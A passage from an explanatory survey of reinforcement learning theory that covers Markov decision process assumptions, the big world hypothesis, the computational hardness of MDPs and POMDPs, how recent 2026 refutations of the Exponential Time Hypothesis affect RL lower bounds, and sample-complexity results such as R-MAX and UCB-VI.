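Risk aversion is harder to classify. In another of their examples, the agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose its goal is to maximize the average return minus four times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a return of 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a return of 1, which has no variance and scores 1. The best choice therefore depends on the first reward, so Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth condition and add that reward to the state.

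This recovers the best policy, but Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, are right that independence is also a problem for goals involving risk. The same agent ranks a certain 1 above a certain 0, but scores a coin flip between them at 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, worse than a certain 0. Since it would therefore turn down a free lottery ticket, one could reasonably conclude that the goal is at fault, not the axiom.

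Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also doubt completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two outcomes. A person may have no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and breakfast. Writing down a reward sets how much one such thing is worth relative to another, even if the designer has no view on that.

### What the state has to hold

Several of these repairs put more of the past into the state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes how game theorists begin with the tree of possible histories and group equivalent histories into states, while reinforcement learning researchers usually begin with the states and so skip the question of which parts of the past matter.

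A state that contains the whole history never recurs, so an agent can learn only by treating some different histories alike. The Markov property does not specify which histories to treat alike.

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, let the next observation depend on the entire history and ask how well a small agent can still do. Their agent keeps its own state and updates it by a fixed rule from the previous state, the action and the new observation. It runs tabular Q-learning on these states, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Its discount factor rises over time, so it plans further ahead as it gathers data.

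They illustrate this with a service station that can hold one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Slow service is free and finishes at each step with probability 1/2, while fast service costs 50 cents a step and always finishes in one step. The arrival rate depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers, but the agent's state records only whether a customer is present. Always serving fast earns 50 cents a step, the most possible.

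Two simpler agents began with slow service and never switched. One assumed that the arrival rate was fixed. The other occasionally tried fast service to see if it earned more, which probably failed because an occasional fast service hardly changes the longest of twelve times. The Q-learning agent eventually earned more than slow service does, on average over 200 simulations.

Dong and colleagues also prove a bound on the agent's regret. Let S be the number of agent states and A the number of actions, and let τ measure how long it takes to assess the best policy that uses only the agent's state. If all histories that share an agent state have the same optimal Q-values, the regret after T steps is at most about

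(√(SA) + τ) T⁰·⁸ + SA T⁰·² + τ⁵

leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of environment states doesn't appear, so it can be infinite. The guarantee improves slowly, though. For large T, halving the bound on average regret takes 32 times as many steps.

Some histories that share an agent state will usually have different optimal Q-values. Dong and colleagues call the largest such difference the distortion, and prove that the agent's long-run loss per step is at most four times the distortion. Some older methods can lose about τ times the distortion. But even with a factor of four, the bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose a bad reputation leaves the station idle for one extra step, on average, before it recovers. The distortion is then about 50 cents, so the bound allows a loss of $2 a step, although the station can't earn more than 50 cents a step. The bound therefore can't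 explain the agent's success in the simulations.

The designer still has to supply the rule that updates the agent's state. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since some programs, such as the game-playing MuZero, learn that rule from experience.

### An agent smaller than its world

The big world hypothesis treats the difference in size between agent and environment as a basic fact about the problem. *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), a page from the Alberta research institute Amii about a talk by Javed, who helped propose the hypothesis, gives a cautious version, in which the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent for many problems, and the agent can't represent the optimal value function or policy. A stronger version holds that the world is always larger, because the agent is part of it.

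If the hypothesis is true, an agent may do better by continually adjusting to its current surroundings than by settling on a final answer. Suppose a quantity switches between 0 and 1 every hundred days, and an agent can store only its prediction for tomorrow and cannot count days. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 every day. If the agent instead predicts whatever it saw today, it is wrong on one day in a hundred, so its average squared error is 0.01. A larger agent that could count to a hundred would never be wrong and would not need to keep adjusting what it had learned.

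Still, this world is an ordinary MDP with 200 states. If the state includes today's observation, "predict what you saw today" is a fixed policy. Whether an agent is learning or following a fixed rule with a memory therefore depends partly on which of its stored numbers we count as the state.

Researchers have struggled to build good tests of the idea. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) complain that existing synthetic environments change in unnatural ways and don't reflect the difference in size between agent and environment. One common approach is to limit the agent's memory or computation. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider such limits arbitrary and object that they restrict the benefits of making agents larger.

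Lewandowski and colleagues instead place the agent inside the environment, as one could build a computer inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn black or white depending on their neighbours. Such an agent is always smaller than its world. They prove that, under a condition on how the agent exchanges information with its surroundings, it is equivalent to an agent interacting with a POMDP that has countably infinitely many states. The standard formalism can therefore describe an agent that is part of its environment, if the state space is allowed to be infinite.

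Their agents pursue "interactivity", measured in the experiments as how much continuing to learn reduces prediction error compared with stopping. Deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain it, while larger deep linear networks sustained more of it than smaller ones. An agent that stops learning scores badly on this objective almost by definition, so the result doesn't show that ordinary tasks require endless learning.

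### Should there be a solution to find?

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan think reinforcement learning focuses on environments when it should focus on agents. The field has a standard model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent, only particular algorithms such as Q-learning. They call this imbalance the environment spotlight. They also object to treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop learning. They call both of these "dogmas", along with the reward hypothesis, which they would keep while acknowledging the conditions it depends on. They want the field to become the scientific study of agents, with agents that solve MDPs as an important special case.

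The habit of looking for a solution comes from the mathematics of MDPs. Every finite discounted MDP has an optimal fixed policy, so a researcher who starts with such an MDP has a defined endpoint before the agent acts. It is less clear what would replace that endpoint. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan leave open what a standard agent would look like, how to measure progress without a solution, and whether regret and sample complexity would still apply.

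In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) object mainly to the assumptions that usually accompany MDPs, particularly that an agent can go back to earlier states. A reader, for example, can never go back to the state of not having read a sentence. If an agent can't revisit its starting state, nobody can estimate a policy's expected return by running it repeatedly from there. Bowling and Elelimy would replace MDPs with arbitrary history processes, and would replace test environments that restart with ones that don't. They also propose a measure of progress.

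Their alternative, hindsight rationality, takes the agent's actual history as given at each step. It compares the agent's expected return over the next stretch of time under two options: carrying on as it is, or switching to another policy. An agent is hindsight rational if the average of these differences tends to zero for every alternative in a chosen set. If the agent chooses its policies with enough randomness, one can estimate an alternative's return by reweighting what actually happened, without rerunning the world.

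The measure hardly penalises early disasters. An owner who wrecks a machine beyond repair on the first day, and then does as well as possible with what is left, has an average regret that tends to zero, because every later comparison starts from the wrecked machine. In the measure's defence, no learner can reliably avoid a fatal mistake it has no way to foresee. Bowling and Elelimy accept that their measure can't fully rank agents, since different agents end up in different situations, and that leaderboards may still need expected return. They also keep the reward, by assuming that the agent's goal meets the five conditions.

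### Why keep the simple model?

Even researchers who study continual learning still use the standard foundations. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins from the MDP and the reward hypothesis. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, defends the MDP on the grounds that it lets researchers state solution methods concisely and precisely.

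Simplifying assumptions also make theorems possible. The Bellman equation and the results built on it depend on the Markov property, and the linear program that tests whether a task has a suitable reward relies on a finite set of states.

Even work that drops the Markov assumption uses these tools. Dong and colleagues write Bellman equations that treat each history as a state. No agent could learn those values one history at a time, but Dong and colleagues need them to define distortion and prove their bound. An MDP can therefore be useful for analysis even when it is infeasible to solve.

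A theorem applies to a real problem only if the problem has the properties the proof uses. Early convergence proofs for Q-learning, for instance, assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, so they don't cover an agent that can't return to earlier states.

### What "general" can mean

The service station shows how much can vary between descriptions of the same problem:

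| What the state records | Is it Markov? | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that has happened | Yes | Unlimited, and none recurs |
| The last twelve service times and the current customer's wait | Yes | More than 10¹², counting times of up to ten steps |
| Whether a customer is present | No | 2 |

The first description is available for any problem with actions and observations. If the goal meets the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it can also be written as a reward on such histories. The MDP is general in the sense that it can express almost anything. But a particular MDP may misrepresent the problem, because the designer's goal breaks an axiom or the state leaves out something that matters. It may also take too much memory to store or too much computation to solve. Even an MDP that represents the problem faithfully may be of no use to a learner.

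The useful description of the station was the unfaithful one, which has two states. The Q-learning agent improved with it, although neither state includes the reputation that its earnings depend on. The first step of the argument from generality is therefore close to trivial if "covers" means "can express", but it needs evidence for each problem if "covers" means "helps to solve". The choice of description also affects the second step, because a worst-case bound for MDPs with 10¹² states gives little idea of how hard the station is for a learner that can improve with two.

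## How much computation can a Markov decision process demand?

Linear programming solves any explicitly listed MDP in polynomial time, but some MDPs with compact descriptions take exponential time under any algorithm. If the agent can't see the state and the problem has no horizon, no program can solve every case, however long it runs.

### An explicit table as a linear program

A linear program is the problem of minimising or maximising a weighted sum of unknown numbers, subject to a list of linear inequalities. The Bellman equation isn't linear, because it takes a maximum over actions, but an inequality for each action can do the same work. For the machine that wears out, with γ = 0.9, the program is to minimise V(good) + V(worn) subject to

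V(good) ≥ 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 V(good) + 0.2 V(worn))

V(worn) ≥ 4 + 0.9 V(worn)

V(worn) ≥ −5 + 0.9 V(good)

Each line requires a state's value to be at least what one of its actions would give. Numbers that satisfy all three lines may be too high but never too low, so the smallest ones are the true values, 77.1 and 64.4. The second line, for running a worn machine, only requires V(worn) to be at least 40, so it doesn't affect the answer. The general program, which Littman and colleagues write with costs in place of rewards, is to minimise Σ V(s) subject to

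V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a

Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal total. Here the dual's unknowns count how often agents, one starting in each state, take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. For the machine, the best plan has discounted counts of 16.1 runs in good condition and 3.9 repairs. These earn 16.1 × 10 − 3.9 × 5 = 141.5, which equals the sum of the two states' optimal values, 77.1 + 64.4.

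The original program has one unknown per state and one inequality per state and action. Leonid Khachiyan in 1979 and Narendra Karmarkar in 1984 found algorithms that solve any linear program in time polynomial in the number of unknowns, the number of inequalities, and the length of the numbers in the program. When Littman and colleagues wrote in 1995, these algorithms provided the only proof that MDPs can be solved in polynomial time, but they were so slow that people rarely used them.

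Adding more processors may not make solving an MDP much faster. Littman and colleagues describe a 1987 result by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis that solving an explicit MDP is P-complete. If anyone found an efficient parallel algorithm for it, every problem solvable in polynomial time would have one too, which most researchers doubt. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis did find efficient parallel algorithms for deterministic MDPs, where each action has only one possible next state.

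### Counting steps without counting digits

The running time of Khachiyan's and Karmarkar's algorithms grows with the number of digits in the table. If the owner measures the machine's chance of wear as 0.2037 instead of 0.2, the table has the same number of entries, but the algorithms may need more additions and multiplications, each on longer numbers. A strongly polynomial algorithm also has to work with the longer numbers, but the number of arithmetic steps it takes depends only on the number of states and actions.

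Policy iteration looked like a candidate, since it compares policies and there are finitely many of them, but its running time depends heavily on how it updates the policy. One version changes the policy in one state at a time, always the lowest-numbered state where a change helps. Littman and colleagues describe a family of MDPs by Mary Melekopoglou and Anne Condon on which this version goes through 2^(N/2 − 2) policies for N states, or about 280 trillion for N = 100, even though the starting policy differs from the optimal one in only one state. Howard's version, which updates every state at once, takes polynomial time on the same MDPs for any fixed discount factor. Whether it could take exponential time without a fixed discount factor was still unknown in 1995. John Fearnley showed in 2010 that it can, for the total and the average reward.

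In 2011 Yinyu Ye proved that Howard's policy iteration is strongly polynomial if the discount factor γ is fixed. The bound is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and 1/(1 − γ). Since 1/(1 − γ) is 10 at γ = 0.9 and a million at γ = 0.999999, each extra 9 adds only one digit to γ but multiplies this term by ten. The guarantee is therefore weak for an agent that cares about the distant future.

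An OpenAI model removed this limitation on November 24, 2026, with a strongly polynomial algorithm for general linear programming. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls this one of the two big open problems in optimisation. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the key claims have formal proofs in Lean. Littman and colleagues had already noted that such an algorithm would also solve MDPs, because every explicit MDP can be written as a linear program. An explicit MDP can therefore now be solved in a number of arithmetic steps that is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions alone, whatever the discount factor.

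The same batch of papers settled a question about the simplex method, the traditional way to solve linear programs. The inequalities of a linear program enclose a many-sided shape, and the simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path always connects any two corners, is false, so on some linear programs every path to the optimum from a badly chosen corner is too long. MDPs don't have this problem. In the dual program, the corners are the policies, and neighbouring corners differ in one state's action, so any policy is at most N moves from the optimal one. In Melekopoglou and Condon's example the distance is a single move, but the method takes a long path because of its rule for choosing the next corner.

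*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player zero-sum games with chance in which both players see everything. Such a game is an MDP with an added opponent who picks the reply that is worst for the first player.

### A formula with 100 variables

All of these algorithms start by reading the table, so they don't help with a problem like the ten-item shop. The shop has a shortcut that avoids the table, but a reduction from 3-SAT gives strong reason to think that some compactly described MDPs have no such shortcut.

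A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three variables or their negations, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₇". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes at least one item in every clause correct. To turn it into an MDP, let the agent set the variables one at a time, in order:

- **State:** the values chosen so far.
- **Action:** set the next variable to true or to false.
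- **Reward:** 1 after the last variable if the formula holds, otherwise 0.

With 100 variables, the MDP has 1 state at the start, 2 after the first choice, 4 after the second and so on, for a total of 2¹⁰¹ − 1 states, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Its description is only the formula and the rules above, which take up perhaps a page or two. Without discounting, the value of the starting state is 1 if the formula has a solution and 0 if it doesn't. A polynomial-time algorithm for solving compactly described MDPs could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

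3-SAT is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP differs from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a particular formula is. Suppose every clause involves three consecutive variables, such as x₇, x₈ and x₉. The agent then needs to remember only its last two choices and whether a clause has already failed, so about 400 states are enough, and value iteration solves this version almost instantly. Even in the worst case, there are much faster methods than trying all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Timon Hertli proved in 2011 that a randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in roughly 1.31ⁿ steps, which is under a trillion for n = 100. The number of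 steps still grows exponentially, and exceeds 10³⁴ for 300 variables.

### Chance, long horizons and hidden states

The MDP for 3-SAT has no randomness, and a solution to it is a list of 100 choices that is easy to check. In a random version, the agent sets only the odd-numbered variables and coin flips set the others. The agent sees each flip before its next choice, so a complete policy must specify choices for about 2⁵⁰ sequences of flips. Nobody knows a quick way to check that a policy for this version succeeds more than half the time. Papadimitriou showed in 1985 that deciding whether such a policy exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger, but nobody has proved even that it is larger than P.

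Hiding the state can make a problem hard even when the table is small. Suppose a formula has 100 variables and 400 clauses. Before the agent begins, one clause is picked at random and kept hidden. The agent sets all the variables in order and gets a reward of 1 if the hidden clause is satisfied. The state records only the clause, the next variable and whether the clause is satisfied yet, which makes about 80,000 states, few enough to list. The agent's expected reward is the fraction of clauses that its choices satisfy, so it can guarantee a reward only if some assignment satisfies every clause. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that POMDPs with an explicit table are PSPACE-complete when the horizon is no longer than the number of states.

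Martin Mundhenk and colleagues proved in 2000 that solving an ordinary MDP is EXP-complete when it has a compact description and an exponentially long horizon. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. To see why the problem is this hard, suppose the MDP must encode whether a program that runs for 2ⁿ steps answers yes. The program may fill 2ⁿ memory cells, far too many to store in a compactly described state. The agent therefore has to defend a claim about the program, starting with "it answers yes at the end".

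The contents of a memory cell depend only on that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier. The agent names what those three cells held, and chance picks one of the three for the agent to justify next. This repeats back to the program's input, where the rules determine directly whether the claim is true. The state is only a time, a position and a claimed symbol, which takes about 2n bits. If the program answers yes, an agent that tells the truth always succeeds, and the value is exactly 1. If it doesn't, the opening claim is false, and any justification of a false claim contains another false claim. Chance might pick the false one every time, so the value is below 1. The difference from 1 may be tiny, so this version of the argument concerns exact values.

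A polynomial-time algorithm for these MDPs would thus solve every problem in EXP in polynomial time, which is impossible. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that programs can solve more problems when they have more time. An exponential-time program can take the text of any polynomial-time program, run that program on its own text and output the opposite answer. No polynomial-time program can match it on every input, because each one gives the opposite answer on its own text.

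Therefore, no algorithm can be efficient on every MDP when the MDPs are described compactly. This is the second step of the argument from generality, and it is proven without assuming P ≠ NP or any other conjecture.

| Problem | Description | Class | Is a polynomial algorithm impossible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | Explicit | P-complete | No, several exist |
| MDP without chance, short horizon | Compact | NP-complete | If P ≠ NP |
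| MDP with chance, short horizon | Compact | PSPACE-complete | If P ≠ PSPACE |
| POMDP, short horizon | Explicit | PSPACE-complete | If P ≠ PSPACE |
| MDP, exponentially long horizon | Compact | EXP-complete | Yes |
| POMDP, infinite horizon | Explicit | Undecidable | Yes, as is any algorithm at all |

The last row is a 1999 result by Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon. No program can decide, for every explicit POMDP with an infinite horizon, whether some policy earns more than a given amount. With discounting, the result still holds, but only for exact answers. If γ = 0.9 and no reward exceeds 10 in size, everything after the first 66 steps changes the return by less than 0.1. A program can therefore approximate the best return to within 0.1 by examining all policies for 66 steps, which would take impractically long but would eventually finish.

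### When the value function is a weighted sum

A researcher who knows something about the problem may be able to avoid these results. A common assumption is that each state comes with a list of d known numbers, called features, and that V∗ and Q∗ are weighted sums of such features. The learner then has to find d weights instead of one value per state. Under this assumption, some algorithms need an amount of experience that is polynomial in d and doesn't depend on the number of states, but they still take exponential time to process it.

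Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) showed in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* that this is probably unavoidable. They used a different encoding of 3-SAT, in which each state assigns true or false to all v variables. The agent sees a clause that fails under the current assignment and must flip one of the clause's three variables. If the formula has exactly one solution, that solution satisfies the clause, so it differs from the current assignment in at least one of the three variables. Flipping such a variable brings the agent closer to the solution, but the agent isn't shown which variable to flip.

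The agent receives a high reward for reaching the solution. If it runs out of steps first, it receives a reward of 1 with a very small probability that depends on how far it is from the solution. Kane and colleagues chose these rewards to make V∗ a polynomial in the number of variables that are still wrong. Such a polynomial is a weighted sum of products of the variables. These products are the features, which are public, but their weights depend on the solution. For example, with 100 variables and products of up to three of them, there are 166,751 features for 2¹⁰⁰ assignments.

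A learner that runs for only polynomial time will almost certainly see only zeros when it runs out of steps, so it can't work out the weights from them. To find a good policy, it has to find the solution. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1985 that formulas with at most one solution are essentially as hard as any others. A polynomial-time learner for this setting would therefore imply NP = RP, where RP contains the problems that can be solved by a fast randomised algorithm that may occasionally miss a solution. NP ≠ RP is a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and nearly as widely held.

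The hardness result depends on the noise in the rewards. If the learner always received exactly the small average reward for running out of steps, it could use that reward to calculate its distance from the solution. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, note that with deterministic rewards and transitions the problem takes time proportional to only d times the horizon H.

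### Stronger bounds on stronger assumptions

Ruling out polynomial time leaves a wide range of possible running times. An algorithm that takes d^(log d) steps isn't polynomial, but it is much faster than one that takes 2ᵈ. Researchers narrowed the range by making stronger assumptions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0. A randomised version extends this to algorithms that use chance. A strong version holds that, as the clauses get longer, no algorithm does substantially better than 2ⁿ.

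Under the randomised hypothesis, Kane and colleagues showed in 2022 that learning with linear V∗ and Q∗ takes more than about d^(log d/log log d) steps. Their construction couldn't give more, because a learner that plays for that long has a fair chance of seeing some of the rare payments. The 2023 paper divides the search into rounds and makes the agent flip variables in every round, which makes the payments exponentially rare. Under the same hypothesis, it gives a bound of about

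exp(min(d^(1/4), H^(1/4)))

leaving out logarithmic factors. The best known algorithm takes about exp(min(d, √H)). A second theorem in the same paper nearly matches the √H, but only when there are far more features than steps.

Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, asked whether a stronger assumption would help. Efficient algorithms exist if the Q-function of every policy is a weighted sum of the features and the learner can query a simulator at any state. They made the assumption about Q-functions only for the policies in a given set, and required the learner to do nearly as well as the best of those. If the set consists of greedy policies, which compute a weighted sum for each action and take the action with the highest, coming within 0.05 of the best is NP-hard. For softmax policies, which choose at random but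 favour actions with higher sums, they proved a lower bound exponential in about d^(1/3), under the randomised hypothesis.

The strong hypothesis gives finer limits on problems already solvable in polynomial time. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Peng and Papadimitriou, 2024) shows that, under this hypothesis, correcting the values in an explicit MDP after one reward or probability changes takes time almost as large as the number of states. With a billion states, one such change could require on the order of a billion operations. Adding a new action to a state takes considerably less time.

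*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi, 2024) uses an assumption from cryptography to derive a class of MDPs in which exploring is harder than the corresponding supervised prediction problem. Even a learner with a perfect tool for the prediction problem couldn't efficiently find a good policy in general. The assumption is about finding a secret set of positions in a string of bits. Each example gives a random string and whether it has an odd number of 1s in those positions. Simple algebra can find the set from a few more examples than there are bits, provided every answer is correct. When some answers are wrong, nobody knows a fast method, and cryptographers have built codes on the belief that there is none. The paper assumes a version of this belief.

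### The refutation of October 2026

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm, found by one of its models, that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, it decides any formula with clauses of a fixed length in about

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor, and even counts the solutions. The fraction by which n is multiplied in the exponent tends to zero, so in the end the time falls below 2^(cn) for every positive c. A Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound that is still enough. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, also formalised in Lean, whose core a Claude model found on October 16 without human input.

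The strong hypothesis implies the ordinary one, so the strong hypothesis is false too. The randomised hypothesis is also false, because both algorithms are deterministic and a deterministic algorithm is a randomised one that makes no random choices. The results about MDPs now divide as follows.

| Result | What it limits | Assumption | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kane and colleagues, 2022 | Polynomial-time learning with linear V∗ and Q∗ | NP ≠ RP | Stands |
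| Kane and colleagues, 2022 | The same, in d^(log d/log log d) time | Randomised hypothesis | Unsupported |
| Kane and colleagues, 2023 | The same, in exponential time | Randomised hypothesis | Unsupported |
| Karimi and Tan, greedy policies | Polynomial-time learning | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Karimi and Tan, softmax policies | Learning in exponential time | Randomised hypothesis | Unsupported |
| Peng and Papadimitriou | Fast updates after one change | Strong hypothesis | Unsupported |
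| Golowich and colleagues | Exploring as easily as predicting | Noisy parities are hard | Stands |

None of the unsupported bounds has been shown to be false. Each proof is a reduction that converts a fast algorithm for an MDP problem into a fast algorithm for satisfiability. The reduction doesn't work in the other direction, so the new algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't provide a new way to learn in MDPs. Computational Complexity makes the same point about the many other results that relied on the hypothesis.

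Translating an MDP problem into 3-SAT and running the new algorithm wouldn't help much either. A planning problem without chance might have two actions, 100 steps and states of 100 bits. The usual translation has a variable for every bit at every step, so the formula has at least 10,000 variables. An algorithm whose running time is slightly better than exponential in the number of variables would still be much slower than trying all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of actions. Computational Complexity gives the same reason why the travelling salesman problem is no easier than before.

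Some of the lost bounds may still hold under weaker assumptions. The 2022 reduction by Kane and colleagues turns a learner that takes d^(O(log d/log log d)) steps into an algorithm that takes 2^(O(v/log v)) steps on 3-SAT formulas with at most one solution. OpenAI's algorithm is slower than that, so such a learner would still give the fastest known algorithm for these formulas, and the bound holds if we assume that no algorithm can be that fast. The exponential bound from 2023 could also hold, with a slightly smaller exponent, if 3-SAT still takes close to exponential time. But a hypothesis of this type has just failed after 27 years, and researchers may reasonably put less trust in the next one.

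### Where the asymptotic results begin to matter

The algorithm OpenAI used to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is slower than the algorithms already in use on every formula that could fit in a computer. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters when it stops being an exhaustive search. The version that achieves the stated bound tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the visible universe has about 80.

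The expression for the running time gives a hint of this. With logarithms to base 2 and no constant factor, log log n / √log n equals 1 at n = 65,536, so there is no saving yet. It falls to one half at n = 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ variables. The hypothesis is therefore still a good guide to any formula that anyone will ever try to solve, and its refutation in October made no difference to researchers who relied on it for practical advice.

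Hardness results can be just as remote from practice. In their 2022 paper, Kane and colleagues show that a learner that takes d^q steps on MDPs with three actions would solve 3-SAT with v variables in about v^(8q + 16q²) steps. For a learner that takes d² steps, this is v⁸⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰ steps with 100 variables, compared with 10³⁰ for trying every combination. The reduction only beats exhaustive search above about 770 variables. A quadratic-time learner that worked on all the smaller cases would not contradict accepted beliefs about 3-SAT, although one that worked on every case would prove NP = RP.

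The linear programming results show the same gap. Huiberts puts the dimension of the smallest shape in the refutation of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture at 10^(10¹⁹), and notes that real simplex programs use tricks that the theory leaves out, such as slightly shifting the inequalities. Versions with such shifts provably run in polynomial time. In 1995, engineers preferred the simplex method, which could take exponential time, to polynomial algorithms that were slower on the problems they had.

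The simple encoding that sets one variable per step is different because it uses the formula itself as the description, so translation doesn't make the problem larger. A planner that took n² steps on every compact MDP with a description of length n would solve formulas with a few hundred variables in well under a second. No known algorithm solves the hardest formulas of this size that quickly, so this limit already matters at sizes that arise in practice.

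## How much trial and error can learning demand?

The limits on computation apply even to a planner with a complete description of the MDP. A learner starts without that description and may need an enormous number of episodes even if it can do any calculation instantly. The results below count only experience, so they hold whether or not P equals NP, and OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 doesn't affect them.

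### One sequence that pays

Suppose an agent takes H steps, choosing one of A actions at each, and gets a reward of 1 only for one particular sequence of actions. This is like opening a combination lock with H dials of A positions each. There are Aᴴ sequences, and a failed attempt rules out only the sequence just tried.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use this problem to find the worst case for deterministic MDPs with a fixed starting state. They define sample complexity as the number of steps an algorithm needs for at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. They prove that:

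- one algorithm solves every such MDP within H⌈Aᴴ/2⌉ steps, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up
- for every algorithm, some MDP requires at least H(⌈Aᴴ/2⌉ − 1) steps.

An algorithm can stay within the upper limit by trying a random half of the sequences and returning the best one it finds. One try is enough to measure a sequence's return, because a sequence always gives the same return in a deterministic MDP. The half it tries contains an optimal sequence with probability at least 1/2.

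If the lock is set at random, an algorithm that tries n sequences and then guesses another finds the right one with probability at most (n + 1)/Aᴴ. This reaches 1/2 only when n is at least Aᴴ/2 − 1. At least one setting must be as hard for the algorithm as the average, and each try takes H steps. An algorithm that succeeds with probability at least 1/2 on every setting therefore needs at least H(Aᴴ/2 − 1) steps.

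With two actions, a 20-step lock needs about 524,000 episodes and a 100-step lock needs about 6 × 10²⁹. At a billion episodes a second, the longer lock would take about 20 trillion years.

The MDP built from a 3-SAT formula in the previous section can also have only one action sequence that leads to reward. But a planner with unlimited computing power could work out that sequence from the formula without making any attempts. A learner facing the lock has no information about it in advance, so extra computing power doesn't help.

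### Optimism about untried actions

Now suppose the agent can see after each step whether its sequence is still correct. It can repeat the part it knows and try a new action at the first uncertain step. Each failure rules out one action at one step, so the agent fails at most H(A − 1) times. With two actions and 100 steps, that is at most 100 failures, compared with 6 × 10²⁹ when the agent can't see its progress. An agent that acts at random gains nothing from seeing the state and still needs about 2¹⁰⁰ episodes.

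The R-MAX algorithm explores deliberately in any MDP small enough to represent as a table. It assumes that every untried action leads to the highest possible reward, makes the best plan under that assumption, and corrects its model as it goes. In a deterministic MDP, an episode that includes no untried action earns exactly the return the plan predicted. Since that prediction was at least as high as the best possible return, the plan must be optimal. Each remaining episode tries some action in some state for the first time. With S states and A actions, there are S × A such pairs, so R-MAX needs at most about SA episodes, or SAH steps when each episode lasts H steps, which is the bound Laidlaw and colleagues give.

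When outcomes are random, trying an action once isn't enough to learn its effects. *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhry and Ren's notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade, credits Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh with the first proof, in 1998, that a polynomial amount of experience is enough. Kearns and Singh's algorithm learns one region of the MDP well, then uses that knowledge to plan a route to less familiar states.

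Later algorithms add a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate. In UCB-VI, which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2017, the estimate is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average V(s′) over the next states seen so far + bonus

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. After each episode, the agent recomputes these estimates from the last step back to the first. In the next episode, it takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed H, so the agent caps its estimates at H. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a simple bonus is about H/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state at that step. With H = 20, the bonus is 20 after one try, 2 after a hundred and 0.2 after ten thousand.

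The bonuses are large enough that the estimates are almost certainly never too low. The agent's loss in an episode is then at most roughly the sum of the bonuses along its path. Each visit raises N and shrinks the bonus, so the agent can't keep losing much in the same places.

### The cost of a table with S states

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an algorithm of this type gets within ε of the best return after about

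SAH³/ε²

episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do substantially better on every MDP of the same size. This is still the best possible bound in the 2026 monograph by Chen and colleagues, and it covers MDPs whose transition probabilities differ from step to step.

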